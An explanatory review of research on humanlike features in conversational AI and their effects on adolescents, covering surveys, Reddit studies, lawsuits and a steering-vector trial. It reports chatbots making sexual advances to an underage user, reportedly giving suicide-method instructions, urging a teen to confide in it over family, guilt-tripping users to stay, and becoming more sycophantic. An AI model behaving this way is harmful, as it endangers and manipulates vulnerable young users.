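# The Evidence for Regulating Humanlike Features in Conversational AI

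## Humanlike chatbots, attachment and what regulators want to change

Governments that worry about chatbots' effect on children and teenagers can ban certain features or restrict access by age. A feature ban forbids certain humanlike behaviour towards minors, such as claiming to have feelings or saying it cares about the user, but leaves the chatbot available to them. New York's 2026 law works this way. An age restriction denies a product or some of its functions to people below a set age, so the company has to find out how old its users are.

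Which of these makes more sense depends on what causes the problem. Suppose a fourteen-year-old starts to prefer a chatbot to her friends. If that happened because the chatbot kept telling her it had missed her, the company could remove that sort of talk without taking away the homework help. If it happened because she was lonely and the chatbot was there at two in the morning, removing the talk might change very little. A government would then have to restrict her access or look for a remedy outside the chatbot.

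Some companies sell companion chatbots, such as Replika, for friendship, romance or emotional support. But people also confide in general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, so *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) focuses more on how a chatbot behaves than on what kind of product it is. The synthesis cites a survey in which roughly two-thirds of American teenagers reported using chatbots of some kind.

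### Features, impressions and bonds

Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities, such as feelings, intentions or awareness, to something that is not human. A humanlike feature is a design choice that encourages users to do this, such as a name, a voice, expressed emotion, memory of earlier conversations or a claim to have feelings. Researchers often call these features anthropomorphic cues.

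In *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, Phillips and de Visser (2026) distinguish a robot's humanlike features from what people attribute to it, because writers on robots often confuse the two. They imagine a robot that has eyes and moves away when a person approaches. One onlooker might conclude that the robot is frightened, and another that it is politely making way. The distinction matters for law because a legislature can forbid a design but not the conclusions users draw from it.

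Users can also attribute different kinds of mind to a chatbot. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) distinguish agency (planning, self-control, communication) from experience (feeling, pain, consciousness). A student who thinks a chatbot is good at planning essays attributes some agency to it, while someone who feels guilty about closing the app attributes experience. A ban on chatbots claiming to have feelings is meant to discourage attributions of experience.

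Attachment is an emotional bond with the chatbot. Researchers measure it by asking, for example, whether users rely on the chatbot, feel understood by it, and are sad when a conversation or their access ends (separation distress). Attachment is not harmful in itself, since people grow fond of dogs, cars and characters in novels, mostly without trouble. Emotional dependence is more worrying. It means that the attachment persists even though it is bad for the user in some way, the user has lost control over it, or it displaces other relationships.

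### Why "parasocial" is an awkward word for chatbots

Many researchers and some politicians call bonds with chatbots parasocial. Horton and Wohl introduced the term in 1956 to describe audiences' feeling that they knew the performers on their screens. *Parasocial interaction* happens during the programme, and a *parasocial relationship* is the felt bond that lasts between programmes. Horton and Wohl described the encounter as "one-sided, non-dialectical, controlled by the performer, and not susceptible of mutual development". In *Ghosting the Machine*, Banks (2026) argues phrase by phrase that almost none of that description applies to a chatbot.

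Banks argues that conversations with chatbots are reciprocal because each side's contributions depend on the other's. Reciprocity in this sense doesn't require intentions, feelings or equality. Unlike a newsreader, who addresses everybody at once, a chatbot answers what a particular user has just typed, and the user replies to that answer. A chatbot with memory can also bring up something the user mentioned earlier, such as last week's quarrel with a sister. Banks also addresses the objection that users merely project an inner life onto the machine, replying that people do the same with their dogs and that nobody calls those relationships parasocial.

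Maeda and Quan-Haase (2024), in *When Human-AI Interactions Become Parasocial*, argue instead that the reciprocity between user and chatbot is an illusion, as it was with television. In their account, a chatbot cannot understand the situation under discussion, so the apparent dialogue is really two one-way streams, one of them a series of statistical functions. The user fills in the missing context and experiences the result as a conversation.

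The two camps can agree on what happened in a conversation but disagree about whether reciprocity requires a partner who means something. For regulation, Banks's side of the argument seems to imply that findings about broadcast audiences may not carry over to a system that adapts to each user, since a presenter cannot adjust to a single viewer. Liu (2025) reviewed the research in *Is Interaction Between Human and Artificial Intelligence-Driven Agents (Para)Social?* and also urges colleagues to keep the concept of parasocial interaction within its original bounds. Still, the bond remains lopsided. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes chatbots as more two-way than television but with no inner life. The word "attachment" avoids this dispute because it describes only what the user feels.

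### Why people respond socially to machines

In the mid-1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, largely by repeating the user's own words back. When one user typed that her boyfriend had made her come, the program printed "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, typed a few sentences to it, then asked him to leave the room.

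Berry and Ciston (2024), who research ELIZA's history, have tried to identify the secretary in Weizenbaum's story. They wondered whether the women in his accounts might be composites, but they accept that his secretary did use the program, and they later added that they were fairly sure of her name. The story is still an anecdote rather than a measurement. Such reactions gave rise to the term *ELIZA effect*, which describes people reading more understanding or empathy into a program than its workings justify.

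The secretary knew she was typing to a program. Freire and colleagues think that knowing this may not protect users of current chatbots either. Until recently, only people produced fluent, responsive language, so readers habitually infer a mind behind it. Neugnot-Cerioli describes teenagers who understand that a chatbot isn't a person but still feel as though it is someone.

Writers on chatbots often cite a much older theory of why people anthropomorphize at some times and not at others. In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) name three causes. First, people know more about being human than about being anything else, so they apply that knowledge to objects with a face or a voice. Second, people want to predict and control what is around them. An article from Chicago Booth, the business school where Epley teaches, gives the example of a car that people credit with a mind only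 when it fails to start. Third, people want company, so those who lack it are more inclined to find it in nonhuman things.

All of this plausibly applies to chatbots. They use language, their users can seldom predict exactly what they will say, and a lonely person has an obvious reason to talk to one. But the theory also suggests that banning humanlike features would have a limited effect. Removing a chatbot's name and its claims to have feelings makes it less like a person, but the user is still as lonely as before and the chatbot still uses language. Phillips and de Visser doubt that anyone could entirely stop people from anthropomorphizing humanlike machines. A ban might still reduce this tendency, but measuring by how much would require experiments.

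### Why adolescents may respond more strongly

Neugnot-Cerioli draws on developmental research to argue that 13- to 18-year-olds should be treated differently. Teenagers turn from their parents towards their peers and become more sensitive to approval and rejection. The brain systems that respond to reward tend to mature before those that restrain impulses and plan ahead, so a teenager may reason well in a calm setting but less well when friends or strong feelings are involved. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) makes a related argument about young adolescents, who are still learning to judge what other minds are like and tend to know less about how AI works. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) adds that young people respond more readily to a system's displays of empathy or authority. If so, a chatbot saying "I'm proud of you" could affect a 13-year-old more than an adult.

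Friendship also gives teenagers practice in dealing with people who sulk, get jealous and change their minds. A boy who expected a laugh and got silence has to work out what went wrong and try something else next time. Neugnot-Cerioli treats this kind of mismatch between expectation and response as one way adolescents learn to revise their assumptions and repair a quarrel. A chatbot that is always available and usually agrees offers little of this practice. EducationHQ reports that Thao Ha of Arizona State University and colleagues worry that teenagers who rely on chatbots may miss chances to develop these skills with people. *Artificial Intelligence Connectedness* (2026) attributes the risk to long and exclusive reliance combined with the way companies currently design these products.

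These claims about chatbots are inferred from developmental research on teenagers' brains, friendships and reactions to feedback. The inference is reasonable, but it could be wrong for several reasons. Teenagers may not treat chatbots as peers. Time with a chatbot may replace television, in which case they lose no practice with friends. The same sensitivity could also help teenagers who use a chatbot to rehearse a difficult conversation and then have it, a possibility that Neugnot-Cerioli takes seriously, especially for anxious or isolated teenagers. The American Psychological Association's 2025 advisory, quoted in Gallagher's *How AI Can Impact Adolescent Well-Being* (2025), warns that adolescents may struggle to tell simulated empathy from real understanding, and concludes that they are likely to trust AI characters more. That conclusion needs evidence from adolescents who use chatbots.

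### From feature to harm

Lawmakers who ban a feature to prevent emotional harm assume that the feature makes the chatbot seem like a person to the user, that this impression leads to attachment, and that the attachment leads to harm.

feature → impression of a person → attachment → harm

Whether a feature makes a chatbot seem humanlike is the easiest part to test. Researchers need to randomly assign people to two versions of a chatbot that differ only in that feature. In practice, they often change several features at once, which shows that the combination matters but not which feature a law should name.

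It is harder to show that the impression of a person causes attachment, because researchers cannot randomly assign impressions. They can vary the feature, measure both the impression and the attachment, and check whether the two change together. But a user might grow attached because the chatbot is useful or always available, and only later begin to see it as a person. Phillips and de Visser expect some influence in both directions with robots. They think much of a design's effect on people probably comes through anthropomorphism, but that each further encounter can strengthen or weaken anthropomorphism. Loneliness could also produce the impression and the attachment separately, as the theory of Epley and colleagues would suggest.

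To test whether attachment to a chatbot causes harm, researchers have to follow people over time and measure something outside the conversation, such as mood, sleep or hours spent with friends. They also need a fair comparison, because teenagers who were already unhappy may be more likely to become attached.

A chain like this can hold at every link and still deliver a small effect. Take some invented numbers, in standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely people's scores spread. Say a feature raises the impression of a person by 0.5, each unit of impression adds 0.4 of attachment, and each unit of attachment adds 0.2 of harm. In a simple linear model these multiply:

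0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04

A trial would need about 10,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size. But an average can hide a large effect on a few people, who may be the ones a lawmaker cares about.

A feature could also do harm without causing attachment. Maeda and Quan-Haase worry that friendly, humanlike talk makes users trust wrong answers and give away private information. The case for an age restriction depends less on how the harm happens. Its supporters need to show that minors are worse off with the product than without it, even after counting its benefits, and that the restriction keeps them out.

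### What different studies can establish

A survey can show how many teenagers use chatbots, what they use them for, and which of them report feeling attached. If the attached teenagers are lonelier, a survey doesn't show whether the chatbot made them lonely or they turned to it because they were already lonely. Asking the same people again some months later helps establish which came first, but something else, such as a divorce or a change of school, may still have caused both. Chatbots can also change substantially while researchers are still collecting their data, as Neugnot-Cerioli notes.

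In some experiments, participants read transcripts of conversations that somebody else appears to have had and judge them. Kim and colleagues showed 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15 two short chats, in random order, between a chatbot and a student whose classmates had ignored her ideas. In one, the chatbot offers sympathy and promises, "I've got your back no matter what happens." In the other, it gives similar guidance and mentions that AI doesn't experience feelings. The chats are nearly equal in length (175 and 179 words). This design can show that wording changes a child's impression of a chatbot without exposing the child to weeks of it, but it cannot show attachment, because a reader has no history with the chatbot. The chatbots also differ in several features at once, and the student's own lines differ too (her day was "awful" in one and "wasn't good" in the other), which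 makes it harder to attribute a change in impression to any one feature.

Long randomised trials give lawmakers the most relevant evidence. Researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot, let them talk to it for weeks, and then compare the groups. Any difference between the groups comes from the chatbot version, apart from the effects of chance and uneven dropout. Neugnot-Cerioli mentions a four-week trial that varied relationship-seeking, which is a chatbot's attempt to form a social bond through behaviour such as humour, simulated emotion and self-disclosure. The participants were adults, so applying the results to a thirteen-year-old still requires an inference about development. Four weeks may also be too short for some harms to appear, and other harms are too rare for a trial to detect. If a harm affects one user in 10,000, a group of 1,000 people will most likely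 include no cases.

Neugnot-Cerioli argues that lawmakers should not wait for such trials in adolescents, because teenagers are taking up chatbots faster than long studies can produce results, and that structured expert judgement has to fill the gap. This argument concerns how much proof a government should require before it acts, so someone could accept it and still think the causal chain is unproven.

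## What is known about harm to adolescents

Researchers have not yet run long trials with adolescents, so evidence of harm to them comes from surveys, users' own accounts, studies of adults and lawsuits. This evidence makes it likely that chatbots have harmed some teenagers, but researchers do not know how often this happens or how much of the harm comes from humanlike behaviour, since a chatbot can also give dangerous advice, turn sexual or keep a child up late at night.

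### How many teenagers use chatbots for company

The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) report in *How Teens Use and View AI* that 64 per cent used chatbots, most often to find information, get help with schoolwork or have fun. Far fewer had used one for casual conversation (16 per cent) or for emotional support or advice (12 per cent). Pew asked what teenagers did with chatbots but not whether the product was a "companion".

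Surveys that ask about companions have produced figures for adolescent use from 8 to 72 per cent, mostly because they count different things. The 72 per cent comes from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025). The American nonprofit asked 1,060 teenagers about "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". According to Robb, the survey's lead author, respondents were told that this did not mean homework helpers or voice assistants that just answer questions. But Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) explains that the definition covered ChatGPT and Claude, because some teenagers use them as companions. A girl who had once told ChatGPT about her day could therefore be counted as a companion user. The figure fell to 33 per cent when the question was about social interaction and relationships, according to Spark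 & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions*.

The low figure comes from Australia's online safety regulator, which counted only products marketed for friendship, emotional support or romance. Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to machines*, found that 8 per cent of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 had ever used such a product, while 78 per cent had used an assistant such as ChatGPT. Half of the assistant users, or about 39 per cent of all the children, had used one for something personal, which ranged from getting advice about their health to chatting about their interests. A law that covered only products sold as companions would miss most of these conversations.

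Two other surveys cover chatbots or AI in general. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17. Internet Matters' *Me, myself and AI* (2025) draws on a survey of 1,000 British children of the same ages. Both give their most striking results as shares of users, so the table converts them into shares of all children surveyed.

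| Survey | Whom it asked | What it counted | Share of all children asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | US, 13–17 | Ever used an "AI companion", including ChatGPT used as one | 72% |
| Common Sense Media, 2026 | US, 9–17 | Ever discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | about 32% |
| McClain and colleagues | US, 13–17 | Ever got emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
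| Herbert and colleagues | Australia, 10–17 | Ever used a product marketed as a companion | 8% |
| Internet Matters | UK, 9–17 | Talk to chatbots because they have no one else to talk to | about 8% |

The two American figures for emotional use, 12 and 32 per cent, differ widely even though the surveys were done within six months of each other. Use may have grown, but the wording of the questions probably explains more of the gap. A boy who asks a chatbot how to apologise to his girlfriend has discussed a personal problem, though he might not call it emotional support. A third American survey, by the Rithm Project, found that 18 per cent of teenagers use AI for personal and relational support, according to Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026). A reasonable estimate is that between an eighth and a third of American teenagers have used a chatbot this way at least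 once.

In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 13 per cent of the children who used AI discussed feelings or personal problems with it at least weekly. When asked whom they would talk to first about such things, 56 per cent of all the children surveyed chose a trusted adult, 32 per cent a friend and 5 per cent a chatbot. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that a higher share of young adults get emotional support from AI than Pew found among teenagers.

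### What young users write about dependence

Surveys with a few fixed questions reveal little about how attachment goes wrong. To study this, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), researchers at Drexel University, analyzed Reddit posts in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*. They narrowed 895,600 posts from 260 communities to 3,930 that teenagers appeared to have written, and took 17,053 quotations from them.

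The quotations fell into seven themes, and one post could belong to several. The largest theme, with 1,730 posts, was the negative effects of dependence, such as guilt, stigma and neglected schoolwork. The second was the chatbot as a constantly available source of support (1,553). Other posts described emotional dependence that affected relationships and wellbeing (844), chatbots that drifted into sexual or stereotyped behaviour (801), and roleplay that influenced the user's identity or memory (664). The remaining two themes were companies' control over the relationship through updates, subscriptions and data practices (584), and adolescents' particular vulnerability, including their reactions to age limits (401).

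Some of the posts describe almost exactly what lawmakers fear. One user reported that a character acted upset whenever the user was going to be away. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though the user knew the chatbot wasn't real. A third woke up to find the site down and had a panic attack. Others gave up sleep or kept choosing the chatbot over revising for upcoming exams.

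But banning chatbots from claiming to have feelings would do little about many of the complaints. Several users wrote that a chatbot kept making sexual advances after they had told it to stop, and one wrote that it continued after learning that the user was underage. These are failures to control sexual content. The lost revision time is harder to classify, because an absorbing story can keep a teenager from studying even if its characters never claim to care about the reader.

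Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, found a similar mixture in 334 Reddit entries by users who could be of any age. They distinguish escapist roleplay, pseudosocial companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes", of which only the second is mainly about a bond with the chatbot. In all three, they say, users can get exactly what they want with minimal effort. If they are right, some people would find it hard to stop using even a chatbot that never claimed to have feelings.

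Nobody verified the ages of the people who wrote the Drexel posts. The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge whether each poster was likely to be between 13 and 17. It treated a stated age as strong evidence, mentions of parents, teachers or exams as supporting evidence, and slang as weak evidence. In a test on 1,000 posts, about 95 per cent of those it labelled as teen-relevant were correct, and it missed about a quarter of the posts it should have caught. The sample could still include a 19-year-old who complains about exams and parents, or leave out a 15-year-old who mentions neither.

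The way the researchers chose the posts is a larger obstacle to estimating a rate of harm. Their keyword search gave extra points to posts that combined attachment with distress or social problems, and their instructions for extracting quotations then prioritised dependence, loneliness and difficulty stopping. This suits a study of overreliance, but nobody can turn the 1,730 posts about downsides into a percentage of teenage users, and the researchers decline to generalise to teenagers as a population. The posts are decent evidence that these experiences occur and of what users think caused them.

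### Reported benefits

The same Reddit posts also describe chatbots helping. One user tried out different pronouns in a chat, found it less awkward than trying them with a person, and came to understand their gender better. Another practised romantic conversations with a chatbot and then told a crush the truth. A third found it easier to describe panic through a roleplay scene than to explain it to someone directly.

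These benefits seem to depend partly on the chatbot acting like a person. For example, someone practicing how to tell a person they love them needs a partner that can act surprised, and interruptions to explain that the chatbot has no feelings would make the practice less useful. A ban on humanlike features could therefore remove some of these benefits along with the manipulation, depending on its wording.

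Surveys suggest that the rehearsal is fairly common. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 40 per cent of AI users had practised conversations or social skills with AI, rising to 47 per cent among those who found it hard to make friends. Chatbots can also direct children to human help. Among those who had discussed their feelings with AI, 39 per cent said a chatbot had told them where to get mental health support, rising to 48 per cent among those who often or sometimes felt lonely. Common Sense Media considers that too low for children who are struggling.

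In the Australian survey, 85 per cent of users said that an assistant or companion had at some point made them feel something positive, and 47 per cent said one had made them feel something negative. Both figures are weak evidence about companionship, because they can include children who felt clever after finishing their algebra or annoyed by a wrong answer. Ten per cent of users said that one reason they used these products was to talk without being judged, which is more relevant to companionship.

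CBS News reports that 31 per cent of teenagers in Common Sense Media's 2025 survey found conversations with AI companions at least as satisfying as talking with real friends. This may be a relief for a teenager whose friends are unkind, but it is a warning sign for one who has started to avoid good friends.

Evidence of benefit has the same weaknesses as evidence of harm. It relies on what users report, usually without a comparison group, and a conversation that calms a teenager in the moment could still make her less likely to talk to a parent later. Posts that report help with pronouns or panic therefore deserve similar weight to posts that report guilt and lost sleep.

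### Does the chatbot or the loneliness come first?

Children who use AI a lot are lonelier on average. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 54 per cent of daily users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33 per cent of children who used AI less than once a month or never. Daily users rated their happiness at 7.9 out of 10 on average, and children who never used AI rated theirs at 8.5.

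The Common Sense Media survey is weak evidence against humanlike chatbots. It counted search summaries, image generators and writing assistants as "AI", so a daily user might never have typed anything personal. Children who struggle at school also used AI more often for schoolwork, and trouble at school could by itself make a child unhappy. Common Sense Media acknowledges that its survey cannot separate cause from effect.

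Herbener and Damholdt's 2025 study of Danish high-school students is more relevant because it concerns companionship. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites it among studies that associate companion use with greater loneliness, problematic reliance or less social contact offline. But the Danish study also surveyed students only once, so it can't establish whether the lonely students were already lonely before they started using companions.

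There is good reason to think that many were. In the Australian survey, 17 per cent of children with a diagnosed mental health condition had used a companion, compared with 7 per cent of children without a disability. Internet Matters found that 23 per cent of vulnerable children who used chatbots did so because they had no one else to talk to, compared with 12 per cent of all users. It counts children as vulnerable if they receive support for special educational needs or need professional help for a health condition. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 16 per cent of the less happy children would take their feelings to a chatbot first, compared with 2 per cent of the happiest.

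Those figures don't rule out that chatbots made the children unhappy. However, Neugnot-Cerioli reads Kim and colleagues' experiment as showing that relational AI appeals more to adolescents with poorer relationships and more stress and anxiety. The participants had only read two short transcripts, so using that chatbot cannot have caused their troubles. At least some of the link between loneliness and chatbot use therefore probably exists because lonely teenagers are more attracted to chatbots.

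Even if lonely teenagers are more likely to use chatbots, the chatbots could still harm them. A lonely boy might turn to a chatbot because he has few friends, then make less effort to find new ones. Only a study that follows teenagers over time could detect this, and the best available substitute is research on adults.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to fictional or user-made characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. All participants were adults, aged 18 to 90 at the start, with a median age of 27. The researchers measured how intensively people used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how much they disclosed. They also asked about wellbeing, including life satisfaction, mood, loneliness and social support.

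Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and people who used chatbots intensively at the start also used them more for companionship a year later, even after adjusting for their initial companionship use (a standardised coefficient of 0.32). Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number who described the relationship in companionable terms rose from 173 to 217. It seems that some people wanted companionship from the outset and others came to it through use.

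The results on wellbeing are much smaller. Use at the start had no detectable direct association with wellbeing a year later, once the researchers accounted for starting wellbeing and later use. They did find an indirect association through continued use, of −0.02 to −0.03 depending on the measure. They also found that people who used chatbots more intensively at follow-up spent less time with others in person, and that people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. For intensity of use, multiplying the two coefficients gives the size of this route:

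−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

A person whose chatbot use was one standard deviation above average would see people less, and this would lower their wellbeing by about 0.02 standard deviations, a very small difference.

Even the direction of causation is uncertain, because the researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, along with later chatbot use and wellbeing. They cannot tell whether participants had withdrawn from their friends over the year or had seen few people all along. For some participants, moving to a new city could explain their chatbot use, their wellbeing and the time they spent with others.

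The study also lost 62.9 per cent of its participants, largely because most of the original group had left Prolific, the website used to recruit them. Participants who used chatbots most intensively and those with higher wellbeing were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical correction for this but accept that it cannot remove bias from differences they did not measure.

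The adult study makes displacement a serious possibility for teenagers but does not show that it happens to them. The effects could be larger in teenagers, for the developmental reasons Neugnot-Cerioli gives. They could also be smaller, because teenagers have to go to school and see people every day, whereas an adult who works from home can spend the whole evening with a chatbot without anyone noticing.

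### Problems with measuring attachment

Better studies of teenagers would also need better ways to measure attachment. Researchers developed the established scales for children's parasocial bonds around characters on television and in other media, and some of the questions change their meaning when the character can reply. For example, a child who agrees that a cartoon dog talks to her is showing how vividly she imagines it, while a child who says the same of a chatbot is describing what it does. Asking whether the character has feelings raises a similar problem, since a child who says yes may only be repeating what the chatbot told her.

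Answers to single survey questions are also hard to interpret. Internet Matters found that 35 per cent of young chatbot users, and 50 per cent of vulnerable ones, felt that chatting with a chatbot was like talking to a friend. Some may have meant that they loved the chatbot, and others that it used the same sort of language as their friends. In a 2026 Common Sense Media survey, 20 per cent of users said it would be very or somewhat hard to go without AI for a month. The question did not distinguish students who rely on AI for essays from those who rely on it for comfort.

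Several research groups have made scales for dependence on chatbots, but Shen and colleagues report that the field has no agreed definition of chatbot addiction. Researchers have mostly borrowed from earlier work on behavioural addiction and social media. Critics doubt that the condition exists, because they see too little evidence that people suffer serious consequences or stop functioning normally. Shen and colleagues think the Reddit posts they studied answer that objection. The posts do describe real trouble, but the researchers looked for people who described their use as addictive, so the posts don't show how many users have the condition.

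It is useful to distinguish reliance from harm, as *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) does. The study examined 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, excluding those that consisted only of storytelling. Signs of possible emotional overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking support, appeared in 63.2 per cent of the conversations and observable harm in 10.5 per cent, so counting every such sign as harm would have made harm appear about six times as common.

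Transcripts also miss any harm that the user never mentions. A teenager may stop going to football practice without telling the chatbot. Parents could report that sort of change, but many don't know to watch for it. In the Australian survey, only 43 per cent of parents whose child had used a companion knew that the child had.

### Deaths and lawsuits

The gravest allegations come from families whose children died by suicide. They concern both humanlike behaviour and dangerous content, which call for different laws.

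*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is mostly about attachment, and its allegations cover every step from humanlike behaviour to harm in one boy. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died. According to Nguyen and colleagues, his mother alleges that he had formed a strong bond with a character on Character.AI, come to regard it as a romantic partner and pulled back from his life offline.

Amaurie Lacey was 17 when he died in June 2025. According to *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026), a chatbot had reportedly given him instructions for a method of suicide while telling him it was "here to help however I can". A ban on humanlike features might remove the friendly phrase, but the instructions would be just as dangerous in impersonal language. To prevent that harm, the chatbot must withhold the instructions and respond properly to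 a user in crisis.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT both discussed methods of suicide with their son and encouraged him to confide in it instead of his family. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. If the allegations are true, the two behaviours may have made each other worse, since a teenager who trusts a chatbot and hides his plans from everyone else is in more danger from what it tells him.

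The chat logs in these cases can show what a chatbot wrote to a particular child, which surveys cannot, and a company can hardly dismiss its own product's messages as a survey artefact. But the logs do not show what would have happened to the same child without the chatbot, or with a less humanlike one. Some teenagers who die by suicide will have used chatbots simply because most teenagers do. To estimate how much chatbots raise the risk, researchers would have to compare those who died with similar teenagers who did not.

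The courts have not resolved the question either. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others, but a settlement does not establish whether the allegations were true. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that they accuse the company of breaking consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. This accusation is broad enough that it could cover a chatbot's expressions of affection as well as its advice on self-harm, and the states may need different evidence for each.

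## What a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot does

Testing whether people would be less attached to a less humanlike chatbot requires giving some of them one. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made the same chatbot more relationship-seeking for some UK adults and less so for others, and followed everyone for a month. People grew more attached to the relationship-seeking versions even as they found those versions less appealing, but their mental health was about the same either way.

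### Turning relationship-seeking up and down

Relationship-seeking in this trial included humour, simulated emotion, self-disclosure, claims to have lived through things and signs of being invested in the user. Users can override a written instruction to be friendly, which is the obvious way to produce this behaviour, and a trial can't compare two versions of a chatbot if participants can turn one into the other. When the researchers simulated users who demanded a different style halfway through ("act more like a tool"), chatbots that relied on written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking.

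The researchers therefore changed the model from the inside. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers before it produces the next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one of these layers:

new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

To find the right vector, Kirk and colleagues assembled about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. A training algorithm then adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made that reply less likely.

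The multiplier λ (lambda) sets how much of the vector the researchers add to the model. At +1 they add one full copy and the chatbot is at its warmest, and at +0.5 they add half a copy. At 0 they leave the model alone, so it is an ordinary Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta. At −0.5 and −1 they subtract the vector, and the chatbot becomes colder and more formal than usual. Simulated users could barely shift the steered chatbot's style. In a preliminary study, 297 people tried different values of λ and found the chatbot steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence.

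The vector's one side effect was to make the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. On a standard test, sycophancy rose from 37 per cent at a dose of −1.5 to 89 per cent at +1.5, doses slightly beyond the range used in the trial. Participants on the higher doses therefore probably got more agreement along with the warmth. Some of the effects below could come from flattery, which a ban on chatbots claiming feelings wouldn't prevent.

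For the main trial, the researchers recruited 2,028 adults who matched the UK census on age, gender and race. They randomly assigned each person to one of the five doses and asked them to talk with the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned half to talk about emotional and personal matters and half to debate government policy, and they varied whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, which mostly made no difference. In a second study, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

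About 91 per cent of the people who started the four-week trial finished it, and dropout was similar across the versions. Its comparisons are therefore far more trustworthy than those of Zhang and colleagues' year-long survey, which lost most of its participants and could not assign them to different conditions.

### More attached, less charmed

The main comparison is between the average of the two positive doses and the average of the two negative doses. Participants gave all these ratings on scales from 0 to 100.

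| What participants rated | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| Chatbot is more like a friend than a tool | +14.48 |
| Perceived understanding (feeling connected and understood) | +10.34 |
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.40 |
| Separation distress | +6.04 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
| How likeable the chatbot was | +5.44 |
| Reliance (acting on its advice, wanting to discuss problems with it) | +2.71 |
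| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| How helpful the chatbot was | +0.22 (not significant) |

To measure separation distress, participants rated each week how far they agreed with a single statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". The six-point gap is modest. Average scores for separation distress, reliance and perceived understanding were in the 40s, so the warmer versions made people somewhat sadder to stop without making most of them miserable. But because assignment was random, loneliness can't easily explain the gap.

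People found the warm versions more engaging but no more helpful, so a company could probably tone down this behaviour without making the chatbot less helpful, at least in adults' judgment.

In the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging over time and the relationship-avoiding ones more so. But sadness at stopping rose by about two points a week on average, and slightly faster at higher doses. People also felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed.

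Kirk and colleagues interpret this using addiction research, which distinguishes *liking* something from *wanting* it. A smoker may crave cigarettes he no longer enjoys, and the researchers think a relationship-seeking chatbot could produce a mild version of this split. The evidence that the split grows over time is weaker than the evidence for the six-point gap. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and people can feel a little sad at the end of any month-long routine. The extra rise at higher doses only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

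The wish for future companionship is harder to dismiss as an end-of-study mood, because the study asked people how likely they were to seek such company from AI again and adjusted for the answers they gave before the trial. The wish also seems to require repeated contact, since the dose had no detectable effect on it a month later among people who had only one conversation.

### The dose that attached people most

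Attachment peaked at a dose of about +0.5 and then fell at +1, as did the chatbot's appeal and the wish for future companionship. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel at a robot that looks almost human. Participants may have been put off when a chatbot gushed or claimed a life it plainly hadn't had.

A rule that removed only a chatbot's most extravagant behaviour could move it from +1 towards +0.5 and leave adults more attached to it. This is awkward for lawmakers because that behaviour is the easiest to describe in a statute and makes the most alarming headlines.

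The researchers also measured how relationship-seeking ordinary chatbots are. They gave 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had another language model score the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. They scored their own steered Llama the same way. Scores rose by almost a point a year. The median model released in 2025 matched the steered Llama at a dose of about 0.28 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.39), a little over halfway from the unaltered Llama to the dose that produced the most attachment.

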